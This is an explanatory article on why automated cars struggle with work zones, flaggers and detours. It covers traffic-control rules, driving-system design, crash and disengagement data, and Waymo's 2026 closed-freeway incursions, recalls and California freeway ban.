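# Why work zones, detours and human flaggers defeat self-driving cars, and what that shows about AI agents

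## What a work zone changes, and how automated cars drive

A work zone is a stretch of road where construction, maintenance or utility work changes how traffic may move. Cones, signs, barriers and people replace the road's normal rules for an hour, a night or a year. Traffic engineers call this temporary traffic control. Automated cars often handle the change badly. In 2026, several robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove into closed freeway lanes.

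Suppose a crew has dug up the right-hand lane of a two-way city street beside an intersection. The traffic signal is still running its usual cycle. A flagger, a worker who directs traffic by hand, stands next to the hole and holds the STOP face of a paddle toward the approaching cars. They stop, although the light is green. A minute later the flagger turns the paddle to SLOW and waves with her free hand. The cars pull around the cones, cross a double yellow line and drive on in the lane that normally carries oncoming traffic.

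The scene is routine. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the US rulebook for signs, signals and markings, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). Its Part 6, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), recommends flaggers or uniformed officers for some closures of this kind, depending on the traffic. FHWA gave the states two years from January 2024 to adopt this edition as their legal standard. The layouts below still apply after a March 2026 revision, because its one technical correction to Part 6 concerns signs for late merging, according to FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*.

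### From the first sign to the last cone

FHWA divides a typical work zone into four areas: advance warning, transition, activity and termination. Closing a single 12-foot lane on a 65 mph freeway shows roughly how large these areas are.

A work zone begins with the advance warning area. At the recommended minimum spacing, a freeway driver passes signs about 5,140, 2,500 and 1,000 feet before the lane starts to close. At 65 mph, the first sign gives nearly a minute's notice. On a slow residential street, there may be only one sign, 100 feet before the work.

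In the transition area, traffic leaves its normal path. Crews guide it with a taper, a slanting line of cones or drums that narrows the closing lane to nothing. FHWA gives two formulas for the taper's length:

L = W × S, at 45 mph or more

L = W × S² / 60, at 40 mph or less

Here L is the length in feet, W the sideways shift in feet and S the speed in mph, which can be the posted limit or the actual speed of traffic. For the freeway lane, L is 12 × 65, or 780 feet of cones, which a car at 65 mph covers in about eight seconds. A 12-foot shift takes the same time at any speed where the first formula applies, because L increases in proportion to speed. On a 30 mph street, the second formula gives 180 feet, or roughly four seconds. The minimum length is L where drivers must merge into a lane that other cars already occupy, and half of L where a lane only shifts sideways.

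The activity area includes the work itself, the lane or lanes still open to traffic, and often an empty space between them called a buffer. A buffer in front of the work can be as long as a car's stopping distance, which FHWA puts at 645 feet for 65 mph. So the closed lane may have a long stretch of empty pavement past the taper, which a system that looks only for obstacles would treat as drivable.

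Traffic returns to its normal path in the termination area. An optional downstream taper of 50 to 100 feet shows drivers that the lane is available again, and an optional END ROAD WORK sign confirms it. Without the sign, the zone ends at the last cone, and drivers have to infer that the ordinary rules apply again.

Much of this is advice. FHWA separates what crews *shall* do from what they *should* or *may* do, and the taper lengths and sign distances are in the "should" category. But an arrow board, a panel of lamps that flash an arrow toward the open lanes, is required when a freeway lane closes. The manual's model layouts leave out many situations, and FHWA expects engineers to adapt them to the site. Two closures that both follow the manual can therefore look quite different, which makes it hard to write a single fixed description of a closed lane.

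How long the job lasts also changes what a driver sees. In the manual's chapter on *Types of Temporary Traffic Control Zone Activities*, long-term work means more than three days in one place. For a freeway lane shift of that length, crews must remove painted lines that conflict with the new path. For shorter jobs, repainting may be impractical, so the old lines stay, and FHWA asks for devices that make the correct path stand out more than the old lines. Most maintenance and utility work is short-term, meaning a daytime job of more than an hour. In these work zones, drivers may see cones marking one path and painted lines marking another. When a job takes under an hour, putting out the cones often takes longer than the work, and a truck with flashing lights may replace some of them. Some work zones move, such as when a crew patching potholes takes its warning area along with it.

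Little of this equipment physically keeps a car out, and the layout works because drivers understand what a row of cones means. Cones must be soft enough for a car to strike without damage. Drums are lightweight, though FHWA notes that they look like formidable obstacles and so "command the respect of road users". When a road is closed to through traffic but open to residents, the barricades usually stop short of the full width, and whether a car may drive through the gap depends on where it is going.

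### Which instruction wins

Several instructions can apply to the same stretch of road, so a driver needs to know which takes priority. A police officer or flagger usually comes first, followed by temporary signs and cones, then traffic signals, then permanent markings. This order is only a rough summary of several federal and state rules.

The top of the order is the clearest. The Washington State Legislature's *Obedience to police officers, flaggers, or firefighters* (2023) makes it a misdemeanor to willfully refuse a lawful direction from an authorised flagger, or from a police officer or firefighter with authority to direct traffic. Washington also requires drivers to treat an intersection whose signal has lost power as an all-way stop, unless a flagger, officer or firefighter is directing them. Washington is only one state, and its statute does not rank the officer above the flagger.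 The statute also covers only people with authority, which a bystander waving a car through does not have.

Under the federal standard, temporary traffic control devices take precedence over permanent ones. Where a work zone needs different regulations, FHWA requires crews to remove or cover the permanent regulatory signs and put up temporary ones.

Signals fit the order least neatly. A lane closed by barricades stays closed when the light is green, but cones that lead cars across a painted line do not cancel the red light at the next corner. A temporary instruction displaces only the rule it contradicts, so a car told to ignore the normal rules in a work zone would break rules that still apply.

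For the same reason, the drivers in the opening scene were obeying the law when they crossed the double yellow line. While the flagger waved them through, a temporary rule replaced the usual one and required an act that is normally illegal. Teaching a machine to do the same is therefore different from teaching it when it may sensibly break the law, which is how people often describe the problem. Under FHWA's manual, when a crew closes one side of a two-lane road, flaggers send each direction in turn through the remaining lane, so half the traffic drives left of the normal center line. Where a temporary center line has to differ from the painted one, FHWA recommends marking it with closely spaced devices.

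The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, draws the same distinction in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo. The agency lists "inappropriately" driving in opposing lanes and "unauthorized" driving in construction zones among the behaviors under investigation. It also asks how Waymo defines the conditions in which a car may use an opposing lane that would be off limits if its own lane were clear. Under this distinction, a car in an opposing lane is at fault only if no rule allows it to be there.

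Such permissions can also expire within seconds. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) shows a sequence from a real drive in which a worker holds up a STOP sign, then switches it to SLOW as a truck passes. Little else about the road has changed. A car that correctly identified the worker, the sign and the truck would still have to detect the switch and infer that it could now proceed.

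### How an automated car drives

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human watches the road and must be ready to take over. The conditions an automated driving system is designed for, such as roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. A company could in principle exclude work zones from that domain, but its cars would still have to recognise them to stay out of them.

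Most descriptions of such a system start from the same few parts, and the flagger scene shows what each one contributes.

Engineers build the map before the trip. It records where the lanes run, which way traffic moves in them and where the signals hang. On the morning of the roadwork, it still shows the right-hand lane as open. During the trip, perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a row of cones, a person with a paddle and a green light. Prediction estimates what people and other vehicles will do next, for example that an oncoming truck will keep coming through the single open lane. Planning uses all of this to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking. If the car cannot determine a suitable action, it may call on remote assistance. A person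 elsewhere looks at the scene and sends advice or a confirmation, perhaps that the lane is closed, while the driving system stays in control of the car.

Any part can fail while the rest work properly. The map may be a day old, or perception may take the paddle for an ordinary road sign. The planner may have a correct picture of the scene but not be allowed to cross the line, and the remote helper may misjudge the scene because the view leaves out half the closure. NHTSA's questions to Waymo cover several of these parts, including how the company limits the effect of traffic devices being moved after the initial mapping, and how it designs and changes the interface for remote assistance. In this inquiry, NHTSA counts software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle" as part of the system, so the investigation covers a bad map or a confusing control-room screen as well as a weak camera.

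Engineers train only some of these parts on data. Perception today mostly uses neural networks trained on labelled images and laser scans, and prediction commonly learns from recordings of traffic. Planning varies most. Some planners follow hand-written rules, some search through candidate paths and score them, some are neural networks, and many combine the three. The map stores facts, although its makers may use learned software to build it. Remote assistance depends on a human's judgment.

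A modular system keeps these jobs in separate components that pass defined outputs to each other. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier modular design for work zones that switches between three modes: following the map, the lane lines, or the edge of the work zone. Engineers can read such a design and, when it goes wrong, find out which mode the car was in. But the design works only if it picks the right mode, and the switching rules may not cover a layout that nobody thought of.

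Hand-written geometry can also fail. Another method they discuss groups nearby cones and draws the tightest outline around each group, called a convex hull. If cones on the left and right of an open lane end up in one group, the outline spans the lane and the software reports it as blocked. The mistake is in the grouping, since perception has found every cone.

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with a single trained network that turns sensor readings into a path. The network that Sahu and colleagues built takes a camera image and, in one version, lidar data as well. It outputs the lane boundaries, the work-zone boundaries and a set of possible trajectories, all as smooth curves. Engineers don't have to write a rule for switching modes, but the code also contains no rule for responding to a flagger. To change how the car responds, they have to change the training or add a check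 on the output.

The label also overstates what the network does, since the network still receives a command to go left, right or straight, and the researchers leave the choice of route to a conventional planner. Many systems fall between the two designs.

### Learned policy, distribution shift and specification gap

Three terms from machine learning describe most of what can go wrong here.

A learned policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does, which engineers train on data instead of writing by hand. Ghosh and colleagues took 30-second video clips of drives through work zones, reconstructed the camera car's path, and used such paths to train networks that predict a route from an image. A car steered by those predictions might keep to the left of a row of drums because human drivers did so in the clips, without anyone having written a rule for it.

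Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Work zones are likely to cause it because driving data contain so few of them. Ghosh and colleagues report that nuScenes, a standard public dataset for self-driving research, has only 19 driving sequences with work zones. Barriers, vertical panels and police cars also look different from one city to the next, so a network trained on barriers in Pittsburgh may miss the ones in Denver.

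A specification gap is a case in which the stated rules or objective give no answer, or one the designers didn't want. Suppose engineers write the rule "never cross a double yellow line" and the cones in a work zone lead across one. Even if the car detected every cone and located the line to the centimeter, it would still stop, because the rule makes no exception for a temporary center line. Training the car on more pictures of cones would therefore not solve the problem.

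A car that drives past the flagger's STOP paddle on a green light may not have recognised the paddle, because its training data held too few of them. Or it may have recognised the paddle and followed a rule that put the green light first. A video of the incident would look the same in both cases, although the first car needs better data and the second a better rule.

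## What the crash, investigation and disengagement records show

Work zones are an outsized problem for automated cars only if they account for a larger share of failures than of driving. A long list of robotaxis stuck among cones doesn't establish this, because a large fleet will produce a long list of almost any mistake.

### The exposure ratio and its missing half

One number expresses this:

exposure ratio = (share of failures that happen in work zones) / (share of miles driven in work zones)

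A ratio of 1 means failures are no more frequent in work zones than elsewhere. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 failures, 90 of them in work zones. If it drives 0.5% of its miles in work zones, the ratio is 9% / 0.5%, or 18. If it drives 3% of its miles there, the ratio is only 3. Because the mileage share is so small, a modest error in measuring it changes the ratio a lot.

The ratio compares a fleet only with its own average, so a high value wouldn't prove that automated cars do worse in work zones than human drivers. Suppose human drivers crash 4 times per million miles on ordinary roads and 8 times per million in work zones, while an automated fleet crashes once per million miles on ordinary roads and 8 times per million in work zones. The fleet's ratio is nearly 8 and the human ratio is about 2, even though both crash equally often in work zones. Comparing automated cars with human drivers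 requires a human crash rate for the same kind of road.

Outsiders can work out only the first of the two shares, and only for crashes. Companies don't have to tell the federal government how far their cars drive, according to NHTSA's guide to its crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In the release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) lists files of crashes, miles by geographic area, and comparisons with human drivers, but no file of work-zone miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), that other companies release little or no mileage data.

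When the regulator, NHTSA, investigated Waymo in 2024, it requested miles by area and by month, with and without a human supervisor on board. It did not ask for the missing figure, and nobody can calculate the exposure ratio from the miles it requested.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving systems. The system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and the crash must have led to a listed outcome, such as a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a tow, an impact with a pedestrian or cyclist, or enough property damage. Before June 16, 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact, so the older reports include many trivial scrapes.

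Neither version of the rules covers a car that enters a closed lane, ramp or area and hits nothing. The newer damage threshold probably excludes some cases that the older rules covered, since a car can flatten a row of soft cones without damaging itself much.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, January 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 through June 2025. Analysts read the reports and coded each crash by type, location and what the automated car was doing beforehand. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and 10% were forward impacts, in which the car hit something ahead of it. In 97% of the rear-end collisions, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. The automated car was stopped in about 60% of all crashes that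 happened with its system engaged.

Wiacek doesn't count work-zone crashes separately, and his categories could obscure them. If a robotaxi stops short at an unexpected row of cones and the car behind hits it, the scheme records a rear-end collision. A companion talk, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), divides the forward impacts into more detailed categories, including fallen debris, speed bumps, chains, gate arms, animals, pedestrians and parked vehicles. Construction barriers have no category and would presumably fall under "other stationary objects". Espeland states that the talk makes no safety claims.

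The raw data would allow a count of crashes in work zones. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the fields of the form that companies used until June 2025, lists "Work Zone" as a possible value in the field for describing the roadway. California's collision form for automated cars has a similar box.

The federal file needs cleaning before anyone filters it for that value. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 through December 2024 and found only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same crash. They then excluded about a quarter of the incidents because the automation wasn't driving, the incident happened off public roads, or it wasn't really a crash. Even a clean count would show where crashes happened but not what caused them. If a distracted driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting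 at a red light beside a trench, that counts as a work-zone crash.

One report does describe the failure itself. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal filing, concerns a Waymo with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix in October 2023. While preparing to turn left, the car entered a lane under construction at 8 mph, and its front wheel on the driver's side dropped off the pavement where part of the road surface was missing. Nobody was hurt. Waymo marked the car as being within its operational design domain, which means the company considered the system designed for these conditions. Waymo said it reported the crash because the car was towed, so the same mistake on intact pavement would not have produced a crash report.

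### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when the system or the test driver switches a car from automated to manual driving during testing. Disengagements can happen without a collision, so records of them could in principle show problems in work zones that crash reports miss. In 2022 and 2023, companies testing automated cars in California had to describe their disengagements in annual reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

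*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, sorts these reports by cause. "Construction zone" is one of five causes in a group for problems outside the driving system, such as obstacles and other people's bad driving. The group accounts for 142 of the 8,151 reports with a known cause in 2022 and 60 of 6,466 in 2023. No single cause in it exceeds 72 reports in 2022 or 27 in 2023, so construction zones account for less than 1% of the reports with a known cause in the first year and less than 0.5% in the second.

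These low shares are weak evidence against a disproportionate problem in work zones, because cars may drive few of their miles there. If a fleet drove 0.5% of its miles in work zones, a 0.9% share of disengagements would be nearly double what its mileage would predict. The study also assigns each report a single cause, so it may list a disengagement caused by a work zone under another heading. When a crew shifts the lanes and the road no longer matches the car's map, the natural label is "mapping discrepancy". That label covers 682 reports in 2022 and 288 in 2023, several times as many as the construction-zone label could cover.

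The descriptions are little help in telling such cases apart. Companies wrote only 238 distinct descriptions for 8,216 disengagements in 2022, and 304 for 6,562 in 2023. They also differed in which disengagements they reported. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and leaves out the disengagements that end harmlessly in simulation. Test drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements across the two years, some of them purely out of caution.

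The statewide totals don't represent the robotaxis now on the road. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports, while Waymo filed roughly 2% and 3%. A change in one company's testing or wording can therefore shift the statewide shares even if automated cars handle cones the same way as before.

Khan and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. One analysed 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and attributed 12% to the environment or other road users. That category also covers weather, worn lane markings, emergency vehicles and debris, so construction accounts for at most 12% of the disengagements analysed. The researchers had already removed every disengagement that happened because a car was outside its operational design domain, so if a company's domain excluded work zones, its work-zone disengagements would not have been counted. The other study sorted more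 than 2,500 reports from 2021 by faulty output, such as a wrong map or a missed object, and had no category for construction.

### The 2024 investigation of Waymo

NHTSA can also learn from complaints and videos about failures that cause no crash. On May 13, 2024, it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24016) of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The opening document, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), covers an estimated 444 vehicles and 22 incidents, 17 of which were crashes. No injuries were reported. Waymo had reported the crashes under the Standing General Order. NHTSA had learned from public sources about other incidents, such as cars entering construction zones or driving toward oncoming traffic.

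Ten days later, the agency had a list of 31 incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) takes 20 of them from crash reports and 11 from elsewhere, mostly social media posts. One post on X showed a Waymo driving in an unpaved area during road work. Another, on Reddit, was about a line of driverless Waymos that blocked the road or stopped inside a coned area near a detour at a San Francisco freeway on-ramp. The car that dropped a wheel in Phoenix is also on the list.

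At least 3 of the 31 incidents, about 10%, involved road work or a detour. That share isn't a sound numerator for the exposure ratio, because NHTSA was collecting examples of particular behaviors rather than sampling everything that went wrong. Social media reports are also skewed toward errors that people see. People film a robotaxi's error on a busy San Francisco street, while the same error on an empty road at night may have no witness. They are also less likely to post on Reddit about a human driver who makes the same error.

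In June 2024, NHTSA extended the inquiry to any similar allegation that Waymo knew about. Its list of behaviors included entering construction zones, failing to follow people authorised to direct traffic (such as police, first responders and crossing guards), and responding to something the car had mistaken for a traffic control device.

The total had reached 367 reports by the time the case closed in July 2025, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, an article on the CarComplaints website. Of these, 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury. The broader definition and another year of driving probably account for much of the increase. About 70% of the reports involved no crash, so a regulator relying on crash filings alone would have missed most of them. The article doesn't break the total down by behavior, so the number of construction-zone entries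 is unknown.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo's self-driving vehicles without further action, citing its analysis of the data and two recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). The first recall followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024. The second, in May 2025, updated the software of more than 1,200 vehicles so they would detect and avoid chains, gates and similar barriers.

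Both recalls addressed collisions with objects. A car can avoid every pole and chain and still drive down a closed lane, so the repairs are little evidence that Waymo had solved the construction-zone problem. Less than a year later, the company recalled 3,871 driving systems of the same generation because they could enter closed freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

### The human baseline

Human drivers also crash in work zones. Sahu and colleagues cite FHWA figures of 891 deaths in US work zones in 2022, including 742 drivers and passengers (83%) and 145 cyclists and pedestrians.

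The same figures include a rate of about one work-zone death per 4 billion vehicle-miles. Multiplying that distance by 891 deaths gives about 3.6 trillion miles, roughly all the driving in the country in a year. The rate therefore divides work-zone deaths by the miles driven on all U.S. roads, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a mile inside a work zone is. Researchers would need crash rates on the same stretch of road before and during the work, with traffic counted in both periods, to measure that.

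Waymo has clearly driven too few miles so far for an absence of work-zone deaths to prove much. Over 270 million miles, drivers at the national average would be involved in about 0.07 work-zone deaths. A fleet ten times as deadly in work zones would still have about an even chance of recording none. This calculation is rough because robotaxis drive a different mix of roads.

Waymo's overall comparison with human drivers is based on far more events. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

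Teoh and colleagues reached a similar figure by another method, although they too relied on Waymo's mileage. They read the federal crash reports from 2021 through 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They did this to make the comparison fairer, since companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't. In about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

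Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 3% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of the difference in injuries arose because nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues also caution that beating the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

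The study's more basic limit for work zones is that it leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate in those years, so its results don't cover the freeway closures of 2026. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a later paper by Waymo researchers (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), gives separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets, broken down by severity and type of crash. These benchmarks will make freeway comparisons fairer, but a freeway average still mixes open lanes with coned-off ones.

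### Why few crashes and repeated incursions can go together

Waymo's crash statistics would include the 13 freeway incursions described in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* only where the car also hit something. A car that enters a closed lane has made a serious mistake even if no one is there, but it crashes only if it hits a worker, a truck or a hole. A freeway closure can contain hundreds of feet of empty pavement, so a car can enter one without crashing.

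Even when work-zone mistakes end in crashes, they barely change an average over all driving. Suppose Waymo drives 0.5% of its miles in work zones, and its injury-crash rate there is ten times its rate elsewhere. Eliminating all the excess crashes would raise its overall advantage over human drivers from 82% to about 83%. The published comparison is therefore little help in judging how safely Waymo drives around road crews.

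The size of the fleet also affects how often a rare error occurs. In a separate investigation of a Waymo that drove past a school bus with its stop arm extended, NHTSA noted that the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency inferred from that mileage, and from its discussions with Waymo, that similar incidents had likely happened before. At that mileage, an error that occurs once in ten million miles happens about ten times a year. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800 years to drive ten million miles.

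Human drivers also make such errors independently of one another, but robotaxis in a fleet run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one car can mislead the next one to arrive.

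## The robotaxis that entered closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or ramps at least 24 times in 2026, and 18 of those incidents happened on four dates. The company had expanded its driverless service onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only the year before, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

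### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

Most of the evidence about spring 2026 comes from Waymo. A manufacturer that recalls a product must explain the safety defect to the regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation, which the company amended on July 2.

The first entry was in Phoenix on April 11, and five more followed there on April 19. In each case the driving system failed to recognise ramp-closure signs, and the car drove past them into a freeway construction zone. Waymo describes these zones as "pre-planned", so a car that already had the closures in its map could have avoided them without reading the signs. On April 20, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including some meant to improve how its cars noticed and responded to freeway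 closures.

On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area made a different mistake, driving between cones that marked the adjacent lane as closed and into lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Waymos, as saying that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A passenger can't tell, though, whether the software missed the cones or detected them and drove through anyway.

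The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board considered the matter on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to conduct a recall.

### The June recall and its remedy

The recall covered 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation driving systems, all capable of driving on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, as one would expect if they all ran the same faulty software. Any of the cars could therefore enter a closure, though it wouldn't necessarily enter every one it met. Waymo owns the whole fleet and repaired it with a software update, so nobody had to bring a car to a garage.

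Waymo told NHTSA that the causes were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone.

The ranking error is the less obvious of the two. Suppose a truck ahead brakes hard while the next lane is coned off and empty. If the software treats a possible collision with the truck as far worse than crossing a row of cones, the car may swerve into the closed lane even when braking would have been enough. This example is hypothetical, because Waymo doesn't name the hazards its cars were avoiding. Avoiding a hazard could explain why a car crosses the cones, but not why it continues through the work area at freeway speed, which Waymo also includes in its description of the defect.

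Waymo attributes what happened in Phoenix to a recognition failure alone. It gives both causes for the seven Bay Area cars, joined by "and/or", so nobody outside the company can tell how many cars missed the cones and how many detected them but gave them too little priority.

The June report also does not specify whether the faulty parts were learned or hand-written. NHTSA lists the defective component as self-driving software, which could be either. The recognition error probably involved a trained network, as perception usually does. The ranking error could have come from a penalty an engineer set by hand, or from a planner that learned its priorities from recorded driving. The recall is therefore good evidence that a driving system can fail at freeway closures, but only weak evidence about learned policies.

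Waymo's remedy had six parts:

- The new software is better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gives construction zones a higher priority relative to other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.
- It improves the response to authorised emergency vehicles in the same situation. Waymo doesn't explain what prompted this change. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a Waymo that sped through a construction zone in May with a couple on board while police chased it.
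- Outside the software, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of cars entering them.
- It also made more remote assistance possible for a car that has entered one.

Only three of these measures aim to keep a car out of a construction zone. The lower speed, the response to emergency vehicles and the extra remote assistance instead limit the damage once a car may be inside, which suggests that Waymo didn't expect to prevent every entry. The lower speed and the response to emergency vehicles also depend on the car detecting that it may be in a construction zone, so they wouldn't help if it missed the signs and cones and mistook the lane for an ordinary one.

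Waymo began installing the software on June 16. In the first version of the recall report, sent to NHTSA on June 17, the company promised only unspecified software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and finished installing the software on June 29.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and the eight incidents presumably include this.

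On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second recall report, which Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones. The autumn incidents involved both the fifth-generation driving system and the newer sixth generation, so replacing the older cars would not have solved the problem.

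Waymo had now made three rounds of changes, in April, June and early November, and its cars had entered closed lanes after each one. The changes may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, but a fair comparison depends on how many closures the cars encountered in each period. If the number was the same, the June changes made little difference, but if it was four times as high in the autumn, the error rate fell by almost 80%.

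Accounts of the second recall mention no closed-lane incidents from late June through September, but this doesn't settle the question either, because freeway service was returning gradually. On July 29, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as beginning. With few cars on the freeways, even unrepaired software might have produced few incursions.

Waymo's school-bus repair raises a similar doubt. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Completing a recall puts the new software in every car but doesn't establish that it works. So far, some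 of the evidence on that has come from drivers and road crews encountering the cars.

### California's order and the second recall

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars in the state. On November 11 it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. While the restriction lasts, Waymo may not operate or test driverless cars on any California freeway.

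The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. It also cited a Waymo that tried to get past a police traffic break on November 6.

The failed repair also counted against Waymo. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May 18 entries. Before its cars can return, Waymo must provide enough evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV hasn't said publicly how many miles or closures would be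 enough.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars stayed in service on surface streets. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service.

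On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for manual traffic control at intersections. The other, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire driverless fleet. The recall report, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The first part describes a recognition error, but "failing to avoid" could mean a ranking error, a path-planning error or the result of not recognising the lane. Published accounts of this recall also leave out whether the faulty parts were learned or hand-written.

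At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. In the meantime, it kept its cars off freeways, which prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes but doesn't improve their ability to recognize one. A Waymo spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company expands into more complex driving. Claims Journal reported that Waymo also attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances. Lane closures are routine on freeways, so anything unusual would have to involve these particular closures or the traffic around them.

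### What "no collisions" proves

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn incidents, but 11 is a small sample for estimating the risk of either.

Let p be the chance that a car entering a closed lane hits something. If the incidents are independent, the chance of getting through all 11 without a collision is

(1 − p)¹¹

To find the largest p that the record allows at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

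p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

If the true risk were above 24% per entry, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. By this standard, 24% is the upper limit, and the true risk may be far smaller.

A much lower risk would still be serious, and it could easily produce no collisions in 11 entries. If each entry carried a 5% chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 entries would be 57%. At the autumn pace, Waymo's cars would enter closed lanes about 100 times a year, so a 5% risk would mean about five collisions a year, some perhaps with workers on foot.

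Waymo and the DMV can therefore both be right about the facts. Waymo describes what happened after its cars entered, while the DMV objects that they keep entering places where people work. The lack of collisions doesn't answer that objection unless the cars have entered often enough to rule out a substantial risk, and a company would be unlikely to want that many entries.

### Why the cars failed together

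The calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent, but their dates make that doubtful. Five entries came on April 19, seven on May 18, three on November 5 and three on November 9.

Burlingame is the clearest case, because three cars entered the same closure. Suppose each closure has a 1% chance of misleading a Waymo. If three cars erred independently, the probability that all three would enter would be 0.01³, or one in a million. If their shared software made them err together, so that a closure misled either all of them or none, the probability would be 1%. The average number of entries per closure is the same in both cases, but shared errors concentrate the entries in fewer closures.

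A badly placed cone can confuse many human drivers too. But they differ in eyesight, attention and experience, and one driver may follow another who has understood the layout. Waymo's cars won't necessarily all make the same mistake either, because each arrives in different traffic and perhaps in a different lane. Other Waymos may have passed the Burlingame closure correctly, but the public accounts don't include a count.

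Sharing software also has an advantage, because once Waymo learns that one car has entered a closure, it can in principle keep the rest of the fleet away. Nobody can do that with a thousand human drivers. At Burlingame, any such warning came too late for at least two other cars, although they may have been close behind the first.

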